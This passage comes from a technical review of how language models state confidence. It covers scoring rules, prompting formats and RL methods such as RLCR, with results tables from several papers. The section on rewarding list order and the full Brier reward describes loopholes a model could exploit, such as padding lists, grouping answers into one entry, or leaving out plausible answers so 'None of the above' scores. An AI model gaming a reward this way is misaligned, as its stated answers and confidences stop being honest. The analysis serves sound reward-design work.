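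When several answers can be right at once, each confidence is a separate probability and the total may exceed 1. The reward is the sum of one term for each answer, so a model earns no extra reward for capturing relationships between answers, such as two diagnoses usually being right together or one ruling out the other.

*Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) studied ways to score several options at once on a test, so that a student gets the best expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. Tan and colleagues restate this setting for language models, in which the model offers N options with a confidence for each and receives a constant bonus if the right answer is among them. On questions with one right answer, the reward used by Puri and colleagues has the same structure, with a bonus of 1. The general condition Tan and colleagues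 proved covers only N = 1.

### Rewarding the order of a list

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) trained medical models to write ranked lists of answers without probabilities. One reward is 1 if the right answer appears anywhere on the list, and another is 1/r, where r is the position of the first right answer. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, the expected reciprocal-rank reward for the list A, B, C is 0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.683.

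The best order runs from the most likely answer to the least likely. Swapping two neighbouring answers lowers the expected reward by the difference in their probabilities multiplied by the difference in 1/r. This is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 for A and B, and 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.033 for B and C, so mistakes near the top of the list lower the reward more.

Neither reward limits the length of the list, and adding answers at the end never lowers either one. A fourth answer that covered the remaining 0.1 of probability would add 0.1 to the order-blind reward and 0.025 to the reciprocal-rank reward. Taveekitworachai and colleagues warn that models may exploit this by writing very long lists, and also tried a version with a length penalty. Requiring exactly K answers, as Puri and colleagues do, removes the problem.

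The basic version of the reward has another loophole because it counts a list entry as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. A first entry reading "A, B or C" would therefore earn 0.9, more than the honest list. A different version uses a language model to judge whether each entry means the same as the reference answer, which can close the loophole if the judge rejects grouped answers.

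A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the answers' probabilities are. A model would list A, B, C whether they were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.04 or nearly equal. Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that confidence rewards such as RLCR could complement their method. The reciprocal-rank reward alone gives a model no incentive to become calibrated, because the model states no probabilities.

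### Rewarding every entry

The full Brier reward depends on the whole distribution. If the true probabilities are p_k, its expected value is

Σ p_k² − Σ (q_k − p_k)².

The first sum is the reward for an honest report, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. The penalty adds up the squared error of every entry, so only the honest distribution maximizes the reward. In the example, with everything else treated as a fourth entry, the honest distribution earns 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36.

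The table compares the expected rewards for five reports on this question. The columns use different scales, so rewards are comparable only within a column. A report is not penalized if it earns the same reward as the honest report. In the reciprocal-rank column, answers are listed from highest to lowest confidence, except in the last row.

| Report | Top answer only | Set of three | Reciprocal rank | Full Brier |
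|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.1, other 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.717 | 0.683 | 0.36 |
| B and C swapped: A 0.5, B 0.1, C 0.3, other 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.28 |
| A and B swapped: A 0.3, B 0.5, C 0.1, other 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.583 | 0.28 |
| A overstated: A 0.7, B 0.2, C 0.1, other 0 | 0.21 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.30 |
| Honest confidences, listed as C, B, A | 0.25 | 0.717 | 0.417 | 0.36 |

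The top-answer reward doesn't penalize the swap of B and C, and the reciprocal-rank reward doesn't penalize the overstated confidence in A. The full Brier reward penalizes both. The only error it doesn't penalize is the reversed listing, which is harmless when each answer has its own probability. But it gives the top answer no special weight. Swapping A and B lowers the reward by 0.08, the same as swapping B and C, although only the first mistake changes the answer a user would act on.

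Under the full Brier reward, a model cannot gain from a deliberate error when the options are fixed, as in a multiple-choice test, because exactly one option is right and the model cannot change the options. On open questions, the model chooses which answers to name. If the checker counts "None of the above" as right whenever every named answer is wrong, the model can cheat by leaving out plausible answers. Naming A, B and C earns 0.36, naming only A and B earns 0.38, and naming only A earns 0.50. A model that names nothing plausible and puts all its probability on "None of the above" earns 1.

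Leaving "None of the above" out of the calculation solves this. The reward then covers only the named answers, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the 2q_y term is zero if the right answer isn't among them. The honest list of A, B and C earns 0.35, and each further answer adds the square of its chance of being right. Naming another plausible answer therefore always raises the reward, but the increase soon becomes tiny. An answer with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.0025. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* likewise finds that its completed Brier score gives models little incentive to write unreasonably long lists.

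### Two scores called "multi-Brier"

Wang and colleagues use the name "Multi-Brier" for the multi-class Brier score of the whole distribution, which runs from 0 to 2. They use this score only to evaluate models. Puri and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the average squared error over the K listed answers, which runs from 0 to 1 and forms part of the training reward. On the example question, the honest report has an expected score of 0.64 under the first definition and 0.183 under the second.

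The scores also differ when the right answer is missing from the list. The multi-class score then adds a penalty of 1 because that answer was given no probability, while the average over listed answers has no term for it. Three nonsense answers at zero confidence would therefore get a perfect average of 0. This does no harm in the training reward, because those answers would also earn nothing for correctness.

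On questions with one right answer, only the factor 1/K separates the set reward from the full Brier reward for named answers. If Puri and colleagues subtracted the sum of the squared errors instead of their average, a list containing the right answer y would earn

1 − (1 − q_y)² − Σ_{k≠y} q_k² = 2q_y − Σ q_k²,

and a list without it would earn −Σ q_k². Averaging the errors makes calibration matter less and finding the right answer matter more. For example, including C adds 0.07 to the reward with the average and 0.01 with the sum.

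### A simpler reward for option probabilities

A model that chooses among fixed options can be trained on its whole distribution without writing it out, because training can use the probability with which the model would pick each option. *Narrow Decision Models* and *SanSi* (2026) describe a reward for which the model samples one option. The reward is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. If the model gives A a probability of 0.5 and samples it, the reward is 0.5 when A is right and −0.5 when it is wrong.

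This reward contains no square, yet training with it follows the full Brier score. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, each update changes the log-probability of the sampled option in proportion to the reward. Let p_a be the model's probability for option a, and let c_a be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The average update is

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

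where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is half the step that would reduce the multi-class Brier score most steeply. Over many questions like the example, a model with honest probabilities would earn an average of 0 for each option it sampled, so training would leave the probabilities where they are. If it had 0.7 on A, sampling A would earn −0.2 on average, and training would make A less likely. *SanSi* compares rewards within a group of G samples, which multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G. With eight samples the step is an eighth smaller, but its direction is the same.

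The method works because the update treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number. It would fail for a confidence that the model writes as text, because a reward of correctness minus the written number would be highest if the model always wrote 0.

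## Prompting experiments: the three formats before training

A model's confidence format affects its calibration even without training. Wang and colleagues asked the same models the same questions with three prompts, one per format, so any difference in the results comes from what each prompt leads the model to write.

Three of Wang and colleagues' five datasets are multiple-choice: MMLU-Pro and two sets of medical questions, MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA. The other two are open-ended. On HotpotQA, the model has to answer from memory because they left out the supporting passages. On MedCaseReasoning, the model has to give a diagnosis from a clinical case, and they kept only the 644 cases that GPT-5 could solve. The table gives average Brier scores for each kind of dataset.

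| Model | Questions | Single number | Ranked candidates (k = 2) | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | multiple-choice | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-4B | open | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-30B | multiple-choice | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-30B | open | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | multiple-choice | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
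| GPT-4.1 | multiple-choice | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4.1 | open | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

The distribution has the lowest score in every row, and the smallest model improves the most. Average accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between formats, so the improvement comes from the confidence, not the answers. The formats rank in the same order for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, but the gaps are smaller, with averages over all five datasets of 0.192, 0.179 and 0.160.

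Wang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-4B, which comes in versions with and without long reasoning, give little support to their claim that long reasoning hurts confidence estimates in most cases. In the single-number format, the long-reasoning version had the better Brier score on all five datasets, averaging 0.396 against 0.499. In the distribution format, it did better on two datasets and worse on three, and the averages were almost equal (0.280 and 0.282). Long reasoning therefore roughly halved the distribution format's advantage over the single-number format.

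### Results by dataset

Most of the improvement on the multiple-choice questions comes from MedXpertQA. It accounts for 74% of the fall in Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice average when the format changes from the single number to the distribution, and 83% of the fall in GPT-4.1's. Both models also improved on the two open datasets, Qwen3-4B much more than GPT-4.1. GPT-5-mini hardly improved on those two, so MedXpertQA accounts for 86% of its gain across all five datasets.

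The last column of the next table shows the Brier score of a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy a on that dataset. This score is a(1 − a). *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) applied the same baseline to a different method. Nobody could use this constant confidence in practice, because it requires knowing the accuracy in advance. The column uses the accuracy from the distribution format.

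| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Single number | Ranked candidates | Distribution | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.207 | 0.173 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.172 | 0.789 | 0.733 | 0.395 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.336 | 0.632 | 0.550 | 0.336 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedCaseReasoning | 0.311 | 0.585 | 0.527 | 0.330 | 0.214 |
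| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.802 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4.1, MedXpertQA | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.240 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.291 | 0.232 | 0.208 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4.1, MedCaseReasoning | 0.655 | 0.284 | 0.248 | 0.211 | 0.226 |

On MedXpertQA, even the distribution format does much worse than the constant baseline. It also does worse than stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25 on any dataset. Its large gain there reduces the models' overconfidence from extreme to serious. On MMLU-Pro, the distribution format beats the constant baseline for both models, which it could do only if the confidences carry some information about which answers are right.

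On MedQA, the easiest dataset for most of the models, the distribution often has no advantage. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on it, and the distribution had the best Brier score only for the three that got less than 80% of the questions right. For Baichuan-M2, a medical model with about 82% accuracy, the Brier score worsened from 0.130 with a single number to 0.161 with a distribution, and ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.148.

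### Removing parts of the prompt

The distribution prompt differs from the ranked-candidates prompt in several ways, and Wang and colleagues tested some of them separately.

Asking for more guesses makes little difference. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B had a Brier score of 0.236 with two guesses, 0.240 with four, and 0.231 with a guess for every option. In the last case the model rates all the options, as in the distribution format, but the numbers don't have to sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues deleted the sum rule from the distribution prompt, the score worsened from 0.174 to 0.250. Rating every option therefore helped this model much only when the probabilities had to sum to 1.

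Removing "None of the above" made Qwen3-4B much worse on HotpotQA, raising its Brier score from 0.336 to 0.585 and lowering its AUROC from 0.714 to 0.558. The removal affected GPT-4.1 less, perhaps because it more often names the right answer. Its Brier score rose from 0.208 to 0.241 on HotpotQA and stayed the same on MedCaseReasoning.

Wang and colleagues also took the model's numbers from the prompt without the sum rule and divided them by their total. This hand normalisation gives a proper distribution without further reasoning by the model. Each cell below gives the Brier score followed by AUROC.

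| Model and dataset | No sum rule | No sum rule, normalised by hand | Sum rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.250 / 0.715 | 0.192 / 0.750 | 0.174 / 0.773 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.721 / 0.531 | 0.216 / 0.553 | 0.395 / 0.564 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.179 / 0.691 | 0.167 / 0.778 | 0.124 / 0.812 |
| GPT-4.1, MedXpertQA | 0.471 / 0.558 | 0.244 / 0.641 | 0.309 / 0.656 |

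### Better judgement or lower numbers?

Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution format works because it makes the model weigh the alternatives and assign its confidence more carefully. A simpler explanation is that splitting probability among several answers leaves less for the top one. This would improve the calibration of any overconfident model, even if it had not judged the question any better.

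Suppose a format lowers the confidence in every answer from 0.95 to 0.70. If the model is right 17% of the time, its Brier score improves by 0.33. If it is right 94% of the time, the score worsens by 0.06. The change helps whenever accuracy is below 82.5%, the midpoint of the two confidences. The real confidences vary, but the results follow this pattern. The gains on MedXpertQA are very large, and the more accurate models have small losses on MedQA.

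Hand normalisation on MedXpertQA is the clearest evidence for the simpler explanation. It cut Qwen3-4B's Brier score from 0.721 to 0.216, compared with 0.395 when the model normalised the distribution itself. But AUROC was slightly lower than with the model's own distribution, so the better Brier score did not come from better separation of right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower confidence in the final answer, which fits the low accuracy on these questions.

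AUROC helps separate the two explanations more generally, because it would not change if a format only lowered all confidences by the same amount. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, AUROC barely changed, from 0.764 with a single number to 0.773 with a distribution, while the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.174.

GPT-4.1 did get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.715 with a single number to 0.798 with two ranked candidates and 0.812 with a distribution. On MedQA, the three figures were 0.679, 0.822 and 0.812. Most of this gain came from considering one rival answer. The full distribution added much more only on MedXpertQA, where the figures were 0.551, 0.583 and 0.656. Lower confidence numbers also cannot explain why, on MMLU-Pro, the sum rule in the prompt beat hand normalisation on both measures, or why GPT-4.1's accuracy was 80.2% with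 the rule and 77.4% without it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a longer prompt, taken from Damani and colleagues, which uses the single-number method but adds instructions to consider alternative approaches and list uncertainties. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's AUROC was 0.739 with this prompt, higher than the 0.714 with a distribution, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.433 against 0.336. Thinking about what could be wrong helped the model rank its answers, but its stated confidence was still far too high. The prompt did not improve GPT-4.1's Brier score on either open dataset.

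Both explanations are therefore partly right. Lower confidence numbers account for most of the improvement in the small model and on the hardest questions. Weighing alternatives also improves the judgement of stronger models, but by a smaller amount.

### Asking about each answer separately

Hand normalisation also raised AUROC compared with the unnormalised numbers, from 0.691 to 0.778 for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Dividing every confidence by the same number would not change AUROC, so the total, which differs between questions, must contain information about whether the top answer is right.

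Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) measured this total in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They had Qwen3-8B produce ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then asked it in a separate prompt for each answer whether that answer was correct. They used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as its confidence. The ten confidences often summed to more than 1, even after correcting for answers that meant the same thing, and the average total was higher on questions the model got wrong.

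They suggest that a model with little information about a topic tends to rate whatever claim the prompt contains as likely. In separate prompts, it might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. If the confidences for such incompatible claims add up to well over 1, that would then indicate that the model has little information about the topic. Dividing each confidence by the total whenever the total exceeded 1 improved the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.190 and AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853.

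Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a model loses this signal when it rates all the candidates together, because it can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up, as in the advertising example. But they did not test the distribution format. Their joint prompt asks for ten guesses without reasoning and does not require the numbers to add up to a set total. It gave a better Brier score than asking separately about a single answer in only two of six comparisons. The two methods also differed in that one used written numbers and the other used token probabilities.

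A fairer test is their version for models whose token probabilities are hidden, which they ran on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They kept the candidates from the joint list, discarded the confidences, and asked for a new written percentage for each candidate separately. After normalisation, GPT-4.1's Brier score improved from 0.337 with the joint list to 0.270, but its AUROC fell from 0.632 to 0.607. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Brier score improved from 0.511 to 0.262, while its AUROC rose only from 0.566 to 0.595. As on MedXpertQA, normalising reduced overconfidence but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

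Without the correction for overlapping answers, the normalised score for Qwen3-8B on open questions worsened from 0.190 to 0.335, because two wordings of the right answer counted as competing answers. Such double counting may be one reason why hand normalisation lowered AUROC on HotpotQA, from 0.758 to 0.698 for GPT-4.1. The total used to normalise there also depends on how many candidates the model writes.

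*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked six chat models for their percentage confidence in each of the four options on MMLU questions, one option at a time. Since one option in four is right, a model that answered 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75. The ECE was 0.676 for the chat version of Qwen3-30B and 0.713 for that of Gemma 3 4B. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their confidences in the four options to a question summed on average to about 370% for Qwen and 390% for Gemma.

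The six models also gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supplied it. When they wrote their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 percentage points. This effect could add to the overconfidence of the single-number format, in which the model chooses an answer before rating it, whereas a model that writes a distribution can rate its candidates before choosing one. Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues test whether this effect contributes to the difference between formats.

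Asking a model for several numbers can make its confidence less extreme even when it has no rival answers to compare. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models to estimate the probability that a statement was true, either with one number or with five numbers for the same probability, with weights that sum to 1. In all 15 model configurations, the weighted average of the five fell at the extremes of the scale 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points less often than the single estimate. The average also usually changed less when the model received new evidence. The questions have no known true probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which estimate was better calibrated.

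### Mathematics

The multi-answer formats do less well on mathematics problems, where a model usually works towards one result and has no obvious alternatives to list. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems from four mathematics contests. Its average accuracy was 57.5% when it only solved the problems, 51.5% when it also stated a single confidence, 49.1% with a distribution and 44.9% with two ranked candidates. Wang and colleagues also found lower accuracy with the two multi-answer formats on OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems.

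Li and colleagues measured calibration on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so differences in accuracy between the formats could not affect the comparison. Average ECE was 0.402 for the single number, 0.321 for ranked candidates and 0.324 for the distribution. AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 in all three. Both multi-answer formats made the model less overconfident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and here the sum rule worked no better than rating two guesses separately. The balanced samples contain more wrong answers than the model gave on the easier contests, so the ECE figures overstate its overconfidence there.

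On simpler arithmetic word problems, Xu and colleagues compared prompts for a single answer with prompts for a list of five candidates, using three models and three datasets. The list lowered accuracy in six of the nine cases and worsened the Brier score in five. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell from 53% to 7%. In some of its responses, the top candidate was wrong but the explanation after the list reached the right number. The prompts of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the reasoning first.

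### Repeated sampling

Having a model answer the same question many times gives another measure of confidence. The simplest method is to count how often each answer appears. Wang and colleagues compared this with all three formats on MMLU-Pro, using up to 16 responses per question. For each format, they summed the confidences for each answer across responses, chose the answer with the highest sum, and divided that sum by the total for all answers.

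The distribution format gave the best results for a given number of generated tokens. It matched the best Brier score of the strongest alternative with slightly more than a sixth of the computation, even though its responses were longer. The single-number format did worse than counting answers.

The way the scores combine may explain much of this. If all 16 responses answer A, the single-number format gives a final confidence of 1, whether each response stated 0.95 or 0.55, because no other answer has any share of the total. In the distribution format, each response can also assign confidence to other options. If the sums include those options, as the description of the method suggests, 16 responses that each give 0.6 to A and 0.4 to other options produce a final confidence of 0.6 in A.

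## Training experiments with a single confidence number

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question to train one copy with the plain correctness reward of RLVR and another with the RLCR reward.

The 20,000 training questions came from a modified version of HotpotQA. The model received eight paragraphs with each question, whereas Wang and colleagues had left out the supporting passages. In the original dataset, each question has two paragraphs that contain the facts needed to answer it. A third of the training questions kept both, a third kept one, and a third kept neither, so the model had to judge whether it had enough evidence. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference text exactly.

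The RLCR model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, the RLVR model writes only its reasoning and answer. To get a confidence from it at test time, Damani and colleagues appended the start of a sentence that states a confidence and let the model finish it.

They tried four other ways of attaching a confidence to the RLVR model's answers. Two were classifiers, which are separate 7-billion-parameter models trained to predict from a question and its written solution whether the answer is right. One was trained on the logarithmic score (binary cross-entropy, or BCE) and the other on the Brier score. The third method was a probe, a linear formula applied to the RLVR model's internal activations. The fourth used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence.

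### Results on HotpotQA

The in-domain test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present. The out-of-domain columns average six other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | AUROC | Out-of-domain AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
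| RLVR + BCE classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| RLVR + Brier classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| RLVR + probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| RLVR + token probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower than RLVR's, well within the margin of error of about 3 points on each figure.

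The RLVR model's Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate of 0.37, and its AUROC is at chance. These are the scores it would get if it stated 100% confidence every time. Most of RLCR's improvement in the Brier score comes from correcting this overconfidence, since a constant confidence of 62.1% would score 0.235 and RLCR scored 0.21.

RLCR taught the model more than to lower its confidence to a single number, though. On held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training, the model was right only 44% of the time. If it had learned to always state that average, it would have been about 18 points underconfident on the easier test questions. Its AUROC was also higher on the mixed questions, at 0.80, probably because the missing evidence made many errors easier to predict.

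Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) hurts calibration, but their results support this only out of domain. On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 in the untrained model to 0.37 under RLVR, because accuracy rose by 23 points while confidence stayed near the maximum. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model was asked for a confidence in its prompt, whereas the RLVR model gave one by completing an appended sentence.

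### Other kinds of question

RLCR's average out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 is less than half of RLVR's, but the results vary widely between datasets.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | Untrained ECE | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
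| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Most of RLCR's remaining calibration error must be overconfidence on SimpleQA, where few answers were right, and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, where nearly all were. The model had learned to report lower confidence, but it did not adjust its confidence enough to the difficulty of unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues point out that RLVR's better ECE on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, since a model that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. RLCR still separated right from wrong answers better on CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.73 against RLVR's 0.50.

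One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both trained models gave a wrong name, the RLVR model with 100% confidence and the RLCR model with 25%.

### Mathematics

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of problems with known answers. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error. In the table below, the in-domain columns show averages across held-out Big-Math problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K.

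| Method | Accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.1% | 47.8% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| RLVR + BCE classifier | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| RLVR + Brier classifier | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 50.9% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

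On mathematics, both classifiers matched RLCR on ECE and beat it on AUROC and the Brier score. They were much better at identifying wrong solutions, but they required training and running a second large model. The RLCR model's written analyses were often generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. A variant with a supervised warm-up wrote more specific analyses and did about as well as the classifiers.

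RLCR was also worse calibrated than RLVR on the easiest of the three datasets. On GSM8K, where both models got about 90% right, ECE was 0.12 under RLCR and 0.05 under RLVR. On MATH-500, where accuracy was about 60%, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.43 to 0.12.

### The reward and the written analysis

The RLCR model was trained with a different reward from the RLVR model and also writes an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two differences, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis at test time and gave the RLVR model the prompt that asks for one.

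| Model trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Brier | ECE | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Changing the reward lowers ECE by about 0.3 whether or not the model writes an analysis, while adding the analysis lowers it by only 0.03 to 0.06 and more than doubles the length of the response. But without the analysis, the RLCR model's Brier score is 0.23, hardly better than the 0.236 it would get by always giving a confidence equal to its accuracy. The analysis therefore contributes a large part of the model's limited ability to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

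This experiment removes the analysis only at test time, after the model has written it throughout training, so the results cannot show how well RLCR would work if the model never wrote one.

In a second test, Damani and colleagues checked whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether an answer was correct, either from RLVR responses or from RLCR responses with the confidence number deleted. The classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better on the RLCR responses, but those with 7 billion did equally well on both. A large classifier can apparently infer the useful information in the analysis from the solution alone.

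### Confidence across sampled answers

A model trained with a single confidence number may give different answers when asked the same question several times. RLCR scores each response separately, so it doesn't directly penalise a model for assigning 80% confidence to one answer and 70% to an incompatible one. Calibration should prevent this indirectly, because accurate confidences in incompatible answers cannot add up to more than 100%.

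Damani and colleagues tested this by sampling several responses to each question, averaging the confidence given to each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. If answer A had an average confidence of 0.6 and answer B had an average of 0.3, the sum would be 0.9. If a model always stated a confidence of 1 and gave two different answers, the sum would be 2.

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered tightly around 1. On the out-of-domain datasets they exceeded 1 but were much closer to it than the RLVR model's. Single-number training can thus teach some of the coherence that the distribution format enforces, but it did so reliably only on the kind of question used in training. A sum of 1 also doesn't show that the model divided its confidence well, since 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B add up to the same total as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

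The confidences also help in choosing between sampled answers. In confidence-weighted voting, each response counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by its stated confidence. If three responses give answer A with confidence 0.2 and two give answer B with confidence 0.7, A wins a plain vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.4 to 0.6. Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting with the RLCR model was more accurate than plain voting, picking the single most confident response, or weighting votes by token probabilities. Sampling several analyses of one fixed answer and averaging their confidences improved the Brier score only modestly, because the analyses mostly led to similar numbers.

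### Repeating RLCR on other models

Damani and colleagues also trained two other models on the HotpotQA questions, and RLCR again produced lower in-domain ECE than RLVR. The ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.23 and 0.36 respectively for Qwen3-8B.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B, with an RLCR-style reward and TriviaQA questions, that failed to change the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned and concludes only that calibration did not emerge easily in its setting.

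The size of the incentive may be part of the explanation. A model that states 0.92 confidence and is right 77% of the time loses only 0.15², or about 0.02, in expected reward from overconfidence. At that confidence, a right answer earns about 1.84 more than a wrong one, so chance variation in which answers are right can easily hide the benefit of a better confidence number. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.59 on the modified HotpotQA questions, and a gap of that size lowers expected reward by about 0.35. Hard training questions therefore give an overconfident model a much stronger incentive to lower its confidence.

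### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used their clipped logarithmic score to train only the confidence. The model answers without written reasoning, then writes its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. They trained one version on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, and another on QAMPARI, where questions have several right answers and the model gives a separate confidence for each answer it lists. They also tested the TriviaQA version on MedQA and CommonsenseQA.

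| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 | 25.5% | 24.8% |
| MedQA (out-of-domain) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (out-of-domain) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 | 68.6% | 71.6% |

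Training hardly changed accuracy, as intended. On TriviaQA, the model became well calibrated and much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Changing the format without training helped less. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues asked the untrained model for five guesses with a probability for each, its ECE was 0.161 and its AUROC was 0.667.

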